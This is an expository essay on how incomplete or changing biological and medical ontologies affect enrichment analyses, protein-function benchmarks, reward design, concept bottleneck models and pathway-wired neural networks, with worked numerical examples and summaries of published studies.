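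Results can also change quickly in an active field. In *Exploring the Evolution of the Gene Ontology and its Impact*, Chen, Takes and colleagues re-examined a widely cited study of the human proteins that interact with proteins of the COVID-19 virus. The study came out in 2020, but its enrichment analysis used Gene Ontology data from 2017. Chen and colleagues compared the top 20 terms for each of 17 viral proteins across the 2017, 2020 and 2023 versions. For the protein Nsp9, the 2017 results shared 13 terms with the 2020 results but only one with the 2023 results. For 13 of the 17 proteins, the Jaccard index between the 2017 and 2023 results was below 0.5. For the other four, the 2017 results were closer to the 2023 results than to the 2020 ones, so some of the changes between 2017 and 2020 had presumably been reversed by 2023.

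A newer version can change a result without improving it. The influenza result clearly improved, because the newer version recovered something that biologists already knew. But Jacobson and colleagues also found annotations that were added and later removed. An automatic annotation of the heart-muscle gene ACTC1 to "apoptosis" appeared and disappeared repeatedly in 2007 and 2008. A curator-reviewed annotation replaced it in June 2008 and was removed in December 2017. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that researchers check which of their significant terms have stayed significant over, say, the last five years. This seems sensible, although in 2012 it would have ruled out the interferon result, which was new but correct.

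Many researchers used an old version without deliberately choosing it. The developers of DAVID, a very popular enrichment tool, did not update its annotations for nearly seven years, and Jacobson and colleagues were struck by how little anyone complained.

### When a correct prediction counts as an error

A biologist can rerun an old gene list with a new release of the annotations. A trained model is harder to update, because its weights reflect the annotations its builders used. Its evaluation scores also depend on those annotations.

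A protein may have functions that a database does not list, which *Phylogenetic Profiling* calls the open world assumption. Evaluators who count every unlisted prediction as a false positive will therefore get biased scores. Suppose a model predicts ten functions for a protein and the database lists six of them. The model's precision, the share of its predictions that count as correct, is 60%. If experiments later confirm two of the other four, its precision rises to 80%, although the model has not changed.

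The size of the problem depends on how much is missing. Tomczak and colleagues found that in 2015, excluding automatic annotations, a third of human protein-coding genes had no annotations they could use, and another 16% had 58% of all the annotations. Other things being equal, a model's apparent errors will therefore include more correct predictions for little-studied genes than for well-studied ones.

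The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), a series of contests in predicting protein function, deals with part of this problem by delaying the scoring. Research groups submit predictions by a deadline, and the organisers later score them against the experimental annotations that have accumulated since. Nobody can look up the answers in advance, and a prediction that had no support at the deadline can turn out to be right.

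In the first contest, a protein qualified for the test if it had no experimental annotations at the deadline and gained at least one afterwards. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods shows an improvement*, the report on the second contest, describes an additional group of "limited-knowledge" proteins, which already had experimental annotations in one or two branches of the Gene Ontology. The organisers tested predictions in a branch where these proteins had none.

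*On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) reports on the fourth contest, in which 70 groups entered 148 methods. The contest covered 46,205 proteins and had a five-year waiting period, the longest so far. Predictions in all three branches had clearly improved since the second contest. But the methods did worse on a new group of "partial-knowledge" proteins, which already had experimental annotations in a branch and then gained more in the same branch.

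One possible reason is that many training sets treat a missing annotation as a "no". A builder may leave a protein with no annotations out of the training data. A partly annotated protein is likely to be included, and its undiscovered functions then become negative examples. The model would have learned that the protein lacks the functions on which the organisers later test it. Ramola and colleagues do say that this group of proteins calls for a new class of methods.

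Waiting reduces the number of correct predictions that count as errors, but not to zero, because curators' records are still incomplete after five years. Editors may also withdraw terms in the meantime, so somebody has to decide whether a prediction of an old term matches the term that replaced it.

However, missing annotations do not explain every apparent error. Aleksander and colleagues report that curators who carefully reviewed methods claimed to be highly accurate found major room for improvement. The Gene Ontology still leaves CAFA's predictions out of its database because they are not precise enough.

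### Rewarding a model for agreeing with the ontology

Some builders now use the Gene Ontology to reward a model during training. One example is rBio, a language model from 2025 that answers questions such as whether switching down one gene in a type of cell will change the activity of another. Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, in *rbio1*, explain that experiments are too slow and expensive to check every answer, so they also used "soft" sources of reward. One source was the predictions of another model, and another was the Gene Ontology. They tried three ways of turning the ontology into a reward:

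- **Keywords.** The reward is the share of the keywords in a gene's ontology entry that also appear in the model's account of the gene.
- **Text overlap.** The reward is a set of ROUGE scores, which measure how closely the wording of the model's account matches the entry. They penalise both missing words and extra ones.
- **Likelihood.** The reward is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the words of the entry.

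These formulas have different effects where the ontology is wrong. Suppose an entry has four keywords and one of them is false. Under the keyword reward, an account that repeats all four receives a score of 1, while an account that omits the false one receives 0.75, so training pushes the model to repeat the mistake. If the entry instead lacks a true function, mentioning that function doesn't change the score, because the formula divides only by the number of keywords in the entry.

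The text-overlap reward penalizes the model more for gaps in an entry. If an entry has four words and the model repeats them exactly, its score for matching single words is 1. If the model adds four different words about a real but unrecorded function, that score falls to 0.67. The likelihood reward increases as the model assigns the entry's text a higher probability, whether or not the text is true. None of the three rewards depends on whether the model correctly answers the question about the two genes.

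Istrate and colleagues found that the ontology reward helped the model detect more real effects but made it worse at recognising when there was no effect. Training on experimental data afterwards restored the balance between the two, whereas using the ontology last lowered performance. They recommend starting with the ontology and finishing with experimental data. That order should also limit the damage from errors in the ontology, at least where the experimental data are relevant to them.

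*Reasoning with cells*, Biohub's article about rBio, acknowledges that training on soft outcomes risks producing an inaccurate model, but reports that rBio outperformed several baseline language models. This is decent evidence, because the main benchmark uses results from real gene-knockdown experiments rather than the ontology. But the model could do well on average and still give poor answers about genes with faulty ontology entries. A better check would compare its accuracy on genes whose annotations curators have since removed with its accuracy on similar genes whose annotations have stayed the same.

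*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a related setup that extracts Gene Ontology terms, and the broader terms they imply, from both a model's answer and the reference answer. If a link in the ontology is wrong, any term below it adds the same wrong broader term to both sets, so comparing them can't reveal the mistake.

### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

The scheme for medical records changed much more abruptly. On 1 October 2015, the United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, and the number of diagnostic codes rose from about 14,000 to nearly 70,000.

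Many old codes have several successors. ICD-9 had one code, 174.4, for cancer in the upper outer part of a woman's breast. ICD-10 has separate codes for the right breast, the left breast and an unspecified side. If a prediction model had an input for 174.4, that input would have been empty for every new record, as if no patient had the disease. A program can easily fix this by converting all three new codes back to the old one. But the old code doesn't include the side, so someone would have to read the notes to supply it to a model trained on the new codes.

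ICD-10 merged other codes. ICD-9 had separate codes for malignant, benign and unspecified essential hypertension, while ICD-10 puts all three under I10. The old records therefore contain more detail than the new ones, and no conversion table can recover the distinction from an I10 code.

A code can also keep nearly the same name while its scope changes. ICD-9 treated a heart attack as acute for up to eight weeks, and ICD-10 for up to four. Suppose a hospital records 100 admissions a month under acute heart attack, ten of them for patients in weeks five to eight. After the switch, its monthly count falls to 90, although just as many people are having heart attacks. A table that matches the two codes by name would not show the change in scope. An analyst would have to compare the definitions, or apply the four-week limit to the old records too, if they include the date of the attack.

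## What does a model do when its concepts leave something out?

An analyst who suspects that a diagnostic code has changed its scope can compare the two written definitions, but a concept that was never in the scheme has no definition to look up. The model's accuracy may not reveal the omission either. A concept bottleneck model predicts only from its named concepts, yet it often does well when an important concept is missing, because training can store the missing information in the exact values of the concepts it has.

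### A missing sign in the decimals

Suppose doctors should refer a patient to a surgeon if the patient has at least two of three signs: bone spurs, joint narrowing and swelling. Half of the patients have each sign, independently of the others, and all three signs are visible in the image. The concept scheme lists only spurs and narrowing.

A model given only the true values of the two listed signs would be right whenever both or neither were present. Half the patients have exactly one sign, and for them the answer depends on swelling, so the model could do no better than chance. Its overall accuracy would be at most 75%.

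Concept values are usually probabilities, however, and anything above 0.5 counts as "present". This leaves room for the detector to vary the value on either side of 0.5. Training might produce these values for each listed sign:

| The listed sign is | Patient has swelling | Patient has no swelling |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Absent | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The final layer adds the two values and recommends referral if the total is above 1. When both signs are present, the total is 1.8 with swelling and 1.2 without it. When neither is present, the total is 0.8 with swelling and 0.2 without it. When only one is present, the total is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 with swelling and 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 without it. Every referral decision is now correct, and every concept value rounds to the correct answer.

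The model can learn this code without anyone designing it, because when builders train both parts of the model together, the error on the answer also shapes the concept values. Raising either value helps push the total above 1 for a patient with spurs and swelling, and lowering either value helps keep it below 1 for a patient with spurs alone. The image shows the swelling, so the detector can learn to give the two patients different values.

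The code increases the error on the concepts, which training weights by λ. With the usual logarithmic error, the values in the table give an error of about 0.62 per patient for the two concepts together, while guessing about swelling gives an error of about 0.35. If the final layer is sharp enough to make nearly certain predictions, the code therefore lowers the total error for any λ below about 0.56. Raising λ may only push the values closer to 0 and 1. Values of 0.99, 0.96, 0.04 and 0.01 would carry the same information with an error of 0.05, which would lower the total error for any λ up to nearly 7, though the final layer would have to be much sharper.

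Suppose that a patient has spurs and swelling but no narrowing, and the detector wrongly gives narrowing a value of 0.9. The total is 1.8, so the model correctly recommends referral. A radiologist sees that the joint space is normal and sets narrowing to 0. Her correction is accurate, but it lowers the total to 0.9, and the model wrongly recommends against referral. A detector that had recognised the normal joint space would have given narrowing a value of 0.4, which would have reflected the swelling. Even confirming a correct prediction can do harm. If a patient has only spurs, the detector gives 0.6 for spurs and 0.1 for narrowing, and setting spurs to 1 raises the total to 1.1, which leads to a needless referral.

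Real models behave similarly. *Measuring What Matters* rounded some of its models' concept values to present or absent. For bottleneck models that used automatically chosen or labelled concepts, accuracy on the affected cases fell by 5 to 11 percentage points, even though no concept switched between present and absent. Supplying the true values instead lowered it by 5 to 15 points. Some of the drop may be due to the new values being more extreme than those the final layer normally received. But the drop from rounding shows that these models depended on the exact values as well as on which concepts were present.

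The effect was larger for photographs of 25 bird species. Before any concepts were corrected, a model trained on human concept labels had an accuracy of 39.6%, compared with 84.8% for a model with automatic labels. Correcting every concept raised the first model's accuracy to 70.6% but lowered the second's to 44.5%. These figures come from a single training run.

### What else causes leakage

Such leakage can also occur when no concept is missing. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) trained several models on pictures of coloured shapes, using the same ten concepts, such as "red" and "circle". It then paired each model's detector with another model's final layer. If the concept values represent the concepts they are named after, these parts should be interchangeable.

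| λ | Accuracy with own final layer | Accuracy with another model's | Concept values that match the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

Chance accuracy is 20% for the task, which has five possible answers, and 50% for a concept that is either present or absent. The ten concepts were enough for the task, so the cause was weak concept supervision. At λ = 0.1, training each detector with five final layers at once and randomly hiding some concepts from each layer raised the swapped accuracy to 48.6%.

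When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez repeated the test on 200 bird species with λ = 1, swapping lowered the score by only half a point. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out leakage. In the referral example, training would naturally raise the values when there is swelling, so two models could easily arrive at the same code, in which case swapping their parts would change nothing.

Some models represent each concept with a list of numbers, which leaves more room for other information than a single number does. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, note that restricting each value to 0 or 1 reduces leakage but does not end it. Training can still make a value wrong when that improves the model's answer.

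A final layer that is too simple can have the same effect. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two listed signs is present. A final layer that only compares a weighted sum with a threshold can't get all four cases right from the true values. But the detector could output 0.9 and 0.4 when one sign is present, 0.6 and 0.6 when both are, and 0.1 and 0.1 when neither is. The totals are then 1.3, 1.2 and 0.2, so a threshold of 1.25 works. The detector now computes part of the answer, and each concept value depends on both signs instead of only the one it names.

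### Scoring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) proposed two scores for leakage, based on mutual information. The mutual information I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Leaving aside any rescaling, the scores are:

concepts-task leakage = I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y), averaged over concepts

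interconcept leakage = I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ), averaged over pairs of concepts

Here cᵢ is the true value of a concept, ĉᵢ is the predicted value and y is the answer. In the referral example, knowing whether a patient really has spurs gives 0.19 bits of information about the referral. The predicted value gives 0.5 bits because it also reveals swelling, so the concepts-task leakage is 0.31 bits. The true signs are independent, but both predicted values reveal swelling and so share one bit, which makes the interconcept leakage 1.

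Whether the example shows interconcept leakage can depend on small differences in definition. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines such leakage by comparing one concept's predicted value with another's true value. By that definition the example has none, because swelling gives no information about whether narrowing is really present.

Makonnen and colleagues proposed a score that takes all the concepts together:

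leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the true concept values are known. In the example it is 0.5 bits, and the predicted values remove all of it, so the leakage is 0.5 bits. This score can detect information that no single concept value reveals. Comparing the errors of two classifiers gives an estimate of it. One classifier predicts the answer from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true and predicted concepts together.

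Makonnen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage. The estimates generally rose and fell with the true level, especially with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. A few estimates from settings with less data were negative, though the true quantity can't be, so small values need some caution.

A leakage score is useful in practice if it predicts what happens when a person corrects a concept. Parisini and colleagues report that their scores predict this strongly and better than existing measures. They also used the scores to study concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a learned list of numbers called an embedding. In the 2025 version of their paper, they claimed strong evidence that these models leak substantially whatever settings their builders choose. The journal version, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based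 Models* (2026), is more careful, treating concepts-task leakage as part of the design and reporting interconcept leakage as an additional finding. This is fairer, because a builder may choose embeddings so that they can carry extra information about the answer. It is harder to see why a builder would want the value for one concept, such as "spurs", to carry information about another, such as narrowing.

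### The robots with unfamiliar feet

With real data, it is hard to know which concept is missing. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using pictures of invented robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. The researchers set the rule that links a robot's body parts to its type. For example, a round head, antennae and a closed mouth each make a robot more likely to be a Glorp, and pointy feet count for more than any of these.

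The robots' feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat. The training pictures include only six of these, and the test pictures include all ten equally often. The researchers compared two concept schemes. One has the concept "pointy or flat", while the other has a separate concept for each of the six familiar shapes, which an annotator might have written down after looking at the training pictures. If a robot has feet of one of the four unfamiliar shapes, all six concepts are false, and the second scheme cannot record whether the feet are pointy because it lacks a parent term. An editor of the Gene Ontology would have placed "pointy foot" above the separate pointy shapes, so that a new pointy shape could at least be filed under it.

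An unconstrained network, which predicts the type directly from the picture, was right 88% of the time. The other models had these accuracies:

| Model | Foot concepts | No corrections | Up to three concepts corrected | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | Pointy or flat | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Standard bottleneck | Six shapes | 77.6% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Concept embedding model | Six shapes | 85.8% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
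| Probabilistic bottleneck | Six shapes | 86.1% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based bottleneck | Six shapes | 74.0% | 74.5% | 84.3% |

With the better scheme, corrections made the standard bottleneck much more accurate than the unconstrained network. With the six shapes, it remained less accurate than the network even after every correction. It then classified 92% of robots with familiar feet correctly but only 77% of those with unfamiliar feet, compared with 93% and 91% under the better scheme.

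The three other designs let information from the picture bypass the listed concepts on its way to the answer, so in principle they could have made up for the missing concept. But none did better than the unconstrained network, and the researchers traced each failure to a different cause.

The concept embedding model did pick up the foot shape, but in a form that a final layer fitted to familiar feet could not use reliably. A simple classifier, or probe, trained to predict "pointy or flat" from the embeddings of robots with unfamiliar feet was right at least 99% of the time. A probe trained on robots with familiar feet was right about those with unfamiliar feet only 30% to 90% of the time, depending on the training run.

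The probabilistic bottleneck had trouble with knees, a concept that was on the list. The pictures were so small that its detector did no better than chance at recognising knees. When someone corrects a concept in this design, a learned code for "present" or "absent" replaces the information from the picture. Training matches these codes to the detector, so the two codes for knees came out nearly identical. Correcting the knee concept therefore added very little and discarded whatever else the model had picked up from the picture.

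The energy-based bottleneck uses one internal description of the picture both to detect the concepts and to predict the type. Retraining it without the concept-learning objective raised its accuracy before corrections by about eight points. Learning the incomplete concept set had made the description less useful for telling the types apart.

These models also provide a small check on the leakage scores. Averaged over the different numbers of corrections, accurate corrections improved the standard bottleneck by 6.9 points and the concept embedding model by 2.1, and made the probabilistic bottleneck 1.4 points worse. Their concepts-task leakage scores were 0.05, 0.10 and 0.11 respectively, so the models with more leakage benefited less, as expected. The energy-based model scored almost zero, but it gained only 3.1 points and barely improved until someone had corrected every concept. *Measuring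 What Matters* explains that this model predicts the type from the picture and not from its concept values, so those values have nothing to leak. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the answer depends on the concepts. The researchers calculated the scores for only one training run of each model, so this is weak evidence.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, and that useful models often need it, mainly because real concept sets are usually incomplete. Labelling many concepts for every training example is expensive, and builders cannot foresee every concept that a future task will need. Generating the list of concepts automatically doesn't solve the problem, because models that use such lists still tend to be less accurate than unconstrained networks. A model whose answer can depend only on the listed concepts will often be too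 inaccurate to use.

For leakage to be benign, a concept's representation has to consist of two parts, one that a person overwrites when correcting the concept and a remainder, R, that the correction leaves alone. Espinosa Zarlenga sets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency.** I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c). The remainder has to carry everything that the input x reveals about the answer beyond the true concepts.
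- **Localisation.** Whatever a concept reveals about the answer has to be in the part that a correction overwrites.

The referral model fails the first condition. It stores swelling in the same numbers that the radiologist overwrites, so there is no remainder.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that penalizes error on the answer when every concept is set to its true value. This term alone would not repair the referral model. If each concept is a single number, setting both to their true values leaves the final layer with only 0s and 1s, and the model is back to 75%. The model needs a residual channel, a path that lets information reach the prediction without passing through the named concepts.

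Suppose the builder adds one unlabelled number, r. If the concepts are held at their true values during training, training can reduce the remaining error only by making r record swelling. The final layer can then add all three numbers and recommend referral if the total is above 1.5. In the patient with spurs and swelling, the detector wrongly reported narrowing, so the total starts at 3. When the radiologist corrects narrowing to 0, the total falls to 2, and the model still correctly recommends referral.

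The added term does not directly force the network to represent concepts in the units where corrections go. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that this happens anyway because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where corrections put it is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere. There is some evidence for this. A network trained with the new term, but not directly trained to detect concepts, still came to represent them in those units. The average score for telling whether a concept was present was 81%, where 50% is chance.

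The main experiment used bird photographs and only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units, trained with the new term, identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck whose final layer had trained only on true concept values. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, and the model with extra units also did better across different numbers of corrections.

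Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.3 of these with the bottleneck, while two training runs of the bottleneck shared 4.5. Without the new term, the leaky model and the bottleneck shared 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way as the bottleneck and is no less interpretable by the usual measures.

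The experiment is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to spoil corrections, but it supports the claim about interpretability less well. The five largest weights can belong to named concepts while hundreds of smaller ones together determine many of the answers. The unlabelled units presumably account for the difference of almost 26 points in accuracy. Someone reading the list of concepts would not know when those units had changed the answer, or why.

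Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either if its concept set is incomplete. This seems to confuse the model's prediction with the correct answer. An incomplete set of concepts cannot fully explain the correct answer, but it does fully explain the prediction of a model without leakage, because that prediction depends on nothing else. A radiologist who disagrees with the 75% model can see that it did not use swelling, whereas with the residual channel she can see only that an unlabelled number was high.

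That number might also record something other than swelling, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. If that hospital treats more serious cases, the mark would help predict referrals, and the new training term would reward the model for using it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern and that leakage can make corrections much less effective when the data change, but regards shortcuts as a general problem with neural networks. The robot results suggest that the new term doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar data. The concept embedding model was trained with random corrections, which Espinosa Zarlenga treats as an approximation of the new term, but it still made little use of what it had picked up about unfamiliar feet.

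*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that leakage about the answer can be useful when concepts are incomplete, provided it is well controlled, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable. This seems right for models that people will correct. If the value for "spurs" also carries information about narrowing, correcting that value will also disturb the model's information about narrowing.

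Leakage also makes faults in a concept scheme harder to find, because the leaky referral model gives no sign that swelling is missing, while the 75% model at least performs badly. A builder who wants the leaky model's accuracy could use it and keep a leak-free model for comparison.

### What an accuracy gap can reveal

The obvious test for a missing concept is to compare a bottleneck model with an unconstrained network trained on the same inputs. A completeness score, of the kind that Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2020, expresses the result as a fraction:

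completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (unconstrained accuracy − chance)

In the referral example, this is (75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.5. The bottleneck has to be free of leakage, or it would also reach 100% and the concept set would look complete. The safest way to prevent leakage is to train the final layer only on true concept values.

A gap can mean that a concept is missing, that the detectors are poor or that the final layer is too simple. These can be separated in three steps:

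1. **Supply the true concept values.** If the gap closes, the detectors were at fault.
2. **Fit a more flexible model to the true values.** If the gap closes now, the original final layer was too simple. Boosted decision trees would do, tested on cases that they haven't seen.
3. **Add the original input to the true values.** If a model given both does better than the flexible model given only the concepts, the input contains something relevant that the concept values don't express.

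The last step also helps distinguish a missing concept from errors in the recorded answers, since random errors would limit both models' performance. But it can't distinguish a missing concept from one that annotators labelled badly, so somebody should look at cases that have the same concept values but different answers.

When a model uses many concepts, even fairly accurate detectors can often get at least one wrong. *Measuring What Matters* includes a task in which models check completed Sudoku grids, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. In blurry pictures, the detectors were right about 92.3% of the individual concepts, but they got at least one concept wrong in 58.7% of the grids.

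The same task shows the effect of a weak final layer. The 27 concepts fully determine whether a grid is valid, so a final layer that simply required all 27 to be true could decide every grid once a person had checked them. Yet when a person checked all 27 for grids that the models had been unsure about, three of the four designs still could not decide on 38% to 49% of those grids. They were often uncertain about grids that broke only a few rules.

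Several causes can also operate at once. For the robots whose feet were described by six concepts, correcting the detectors' errors improved the standard bottleneck from 77.6% to 85.7%. Replacing the six concepts with "pointy or flat" added another six points. So the detectors and the concept scheme both hurt performance, and to a similar extent.

The completeness score would have missed most of this. After corrections, the six-shape scheme scores (85.7 − 50) / (88 − 50) = 0.94, which looks almost complete. The better scheme scores 1.11, above the supposed maximum of 1, because the unconstrained network used as the ceiling could not detect the robots' knees either. The score compares the concepts only with what one network detected in the input. Elbows also affected a robot's type but were hard to detect in the small pictures, so no comparison with that network would have revealed that both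 schemes left them out.

The choice of test cases matters even more. Among robots with familiar feet, the six concepts always determine whether the feet are pointy, so the scheme is no worse than the better one. After corrections, the two versions of the bottleneck were 92% and 93% accurate on these robots, so the builders would have found almost no gap if they had tested only on the foot shapes in their training pictures. They could have exposed the fault by training the model without one familiar foot shape at a time, then testing it on that shape.

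## Does a network wired after an ontology depend on the ontology being right?

To test whether a network wired after an ontology depends on the ontology being right, researchers can randomly shuffle the links between the ontology's terms, retrain the network and see how much worse its predictions get. For most networks tested this way, the predictions get no worse. A few mistaken links are therefore unlikely to be detectable from such a network's accuracy.

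### DCell

An influential early example is DCell, the Ideker Lab's model of a yeast cell. In *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2018) arranged 2,526 parts and processes of the cell in a hierarchy and gave each one its own group of units. Each group sends its output only to the groups directly above it. Deleting a DNA repair gene therefore changes the output of the units for DNA repair, then of those for broader processes, and finally the predicted growth of the cell. The lab trained DCell on about 12 million measurements of yeast with a few genes deleted, usually two.

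This design is attractive because a biologist can look up the state of any named part of the cell during a prediction. Ma and colleagues found that 484 of the 2,526 groups accounted for 80% of the importance for predicting growth. But this is a finding about yeast only if the units represent the terms they are named after.

Selby and colleagues reviewed 86 papers on such networks and found that the networks predict about as well as fully connected ones, with far fewer connections. That comparison can't show whether the biology helped or whether having fewer connections was enough. Results from ParsVNN, one of the models they describe, suggest that much of the ontology's structure is dispensable. Its builders pruned redundant parts of a drug-response network descended from DCell, removing up to 90% of the genes, and accuracy rose on five datasets.

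### Shuffling the pathways

Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, separated the two explanations by shuffling the links of 15 published networks. Most of these networks use Reactome or KEGG, databases of pathways, which are sets of genes that work together in some process. Only one uses the Gene Ontology, alongside KEGG. In the wired networks, the researchers replaced the connections with random ones, keeping the same number per unit. The shuffled version was as sparse as the original, but its "pathways" were arbitrary groups of genes. They trained and tested each version 20 times, with a different random split of the data each time.

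None of the networks did significantly better with real pathways, and three (PathDNN, MPVNN and DeepKEGG) did significantly better with random ones. These are some of the scores, on measures where 1 is perfect:

| Network | Task | Real pathways | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathDNN | Sensitivity to drugs | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| DeepKEGG | Return of a cancer | 0.892 | 0.897 |
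| P-NET | State of a prostate cancer | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | 0.974 | 0.974 |

The advantages of random wiring are tiny, and because the 20 tests reuse the same samples, the significance tests may overstate the certainty of these differences. It is safer to conclude that random pathways were about as good as real ones. If anything, the comparison favoured the real pathways, because the researchers trained the shuffled networks with settings chosen for the original ones. They also got similar results from 30 different shuffles on five of the networks, so a lucky shuffle does not explain the findings.

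Caranzano and colleagues attribute the benefit of pathways to sparsity. A network with fewer weights is less able to memorise chance patterns in a small dataset. Even the level of sparsity that the pathways imply was not special, since two of the five networks tested did significantly better at another level.

Arbitrary groups of genes work so well because a disease often changes the activity of many genes at once. Suppose 5% of all genes carry a useful signal and a unit receives input from 50 genes picked at random. The chance that at least one of them is useful is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Training can then give any useful genes large weights and the others small ones.

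The shuffled networks also picked out relevant genes. Of the 100 inputs that DeepKEGG ranked highest, 21 had known links to tumours when the network used the real pathways, and 20 when it used random ones. The two lists may have contained different genes, but the rankings from the real and shuffled versions of another network, BINN, had a correlation of 0.56. Shuffling doesn't change each gene's data, so a gene that predicts the disease can still do so through a different unit. A sensible list of disease genes therefore isn't evidence that the pathway units mean anything. In the shuffled network, a unit labelled "insulin signalling" would collect signals from genes unrelated to insulin.

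Caranzano and colleagues removed the most predictive inputs in stages to test whether a few very predictive genes had made the pathways unnecessary. The real pathways still gave no significant advantage. They suggest that the databases may omit important genes, or that fixed pathways may poorly describe processes that change during a disease. The real pathways may therefore have failed to help partly because they were wrong or incomplete.

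### Different weights, same predictions

Even a perfectly correct ontology does not guarantee that training will give its units the right meanings. Take a network with one gene, one pathway unit and two weights. The gene's activity is x, the pathway's activity is a × x, and the prediction is

y = b × (a × x)

The prediction is 6x if a = 2 and b = 3, or if a = 6 and b = 1. For x = 1, the pathway's activity is 2 in the first network and 6 in the second. Because the two networks make the same prediction for every x, no data on genes and outcomes can distinguish them, which is called non-identifiability.

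A change of scale like this is fairly harmless, because the pathway contributes the same amount to the prediction either way. The problem is worse when a gene belongs to two pathways. Suppose a gene with input x feeds "immune response" with weight p and "cell death" with weight q, and the network adds the two results to predict (p + q) × x. If the gene acts only through the immune response, the right weights might be p = 1 and q = 0, but p = 0 and q = 1 give the same predictions and would lead a biologist reading the network to credit the wrong pathway.

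*The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks*, a preprint from May 2026, tested for this problem under ideal conditions. A "teacher" network generated noise-free data, and a "student" network with identical wiring learned from the teacher's inputs and outputs. The student could reproduce the teacher's outputs perfectly without recovering either the weights from genes to pathways or the pathways' activities. This happened for classification, regression and survival tasks, and with different biological structures and network depths.

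The student network had advantages that a real network lacks, including wiring that was correct by construction. The problem arose anyway, so correcting the ontology would not fix it. The preprint concludes that builders need to add constraints that make the internal values identifiable. In a concept bottleneck model, the true concept values provide that constraint, but biologists rarely have measurements of a pathway's activity to train against.

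Real networks show the same instability. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times on the same data with different random starting weights. P-NET uses 3,073 pathways to predict whether prostate cancer has spread. Its accuracy stayed about the same, but the importance of some units changed, and in two of its six layers the unit that ranked first in the published network typically came second. For DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, the correlation between two training runs' importance scores ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. Changes of scale alone would not explain this, because they don't change a unit's contribution to the prediction.

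### When the real ontology helped

The best evidence on the other side comes from GONNECT, a network wired after the biological process branch of the Gene Ontology. In *From Latent to Blatant Space*, a master's thesis at Delft, Lieftinck (2025) trained it on 9,797 tumour samples covering 32 types of cancer. GONNECT is an autoencoder, meaning that it compresses its input, the activity of 1,000 genes, into 109 numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Each of the 109 numbers belongs to a Gene Ontology term.

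Lieftinck had to alter the ontology to fit it into layers. He merged terms with few children into their parents, which left 623 terms, and added 2,369 placeholder units, which pass a signal on unchanged, wherever a link would otherwise skip a layer. He then made a shuffled version by repeatedly picking two links and swapping their endpoints. This gave every unit new neighbours but kept its number of incoming and outgoing links the same.

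The network with the real wiring rebuilt the genes' activity more accurately than the one with shuffled wiring, whether Lieftinck used the wiring to compress the data, to rebuild them or for both. But it had no clear advantage in separating the types of cancer. The shuffled network seemed slightly better at this on average, though its results varied more between runs.

These results suggest that how much the ontology's correctness matters depends largely on the task. Suppose genes A and B always rise and fall together, as do C and D, but the two pairs vary independently. A network has to store the genes' activity in two units, then reconstruct each gene's activity by multiplying its unit's value by a fixed weight. If the wiring groups A with B and C with D, one number per pair is enough. If a shuffle groups A with C and B with D, each unit has to reconstruct two independent genes from one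 number, and it will get at least one of them wrong. Now suppose the task is only to predict a disease that raises A and B. The shuffled network can still do this well, because its first unit can use A and ignore C.

Most of the networks that Caranzano and colleagues tested predict a single outcome for each patient, so they could succeed with one good path from the genes to the outcome. An autoencoder has to preserve information about all the genes, so knowing which genes vary together is more useful to it. Separating cancer types is closer to predicting an outcome, and the real wiring had no clear advantage at that task even in GONNECT.

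Other explanations are possible. GONNECT uses a different source of knowledge from most of the other networks, and Lieftinck's comparison used five training runs per version and a single collection of tumours. The follow-up paper by Verlaan, Lieftinck and colleagues has a more sceptical title, *A critical evaluation of Gene Ontology priors in biologically-informed neural networks* (2026).

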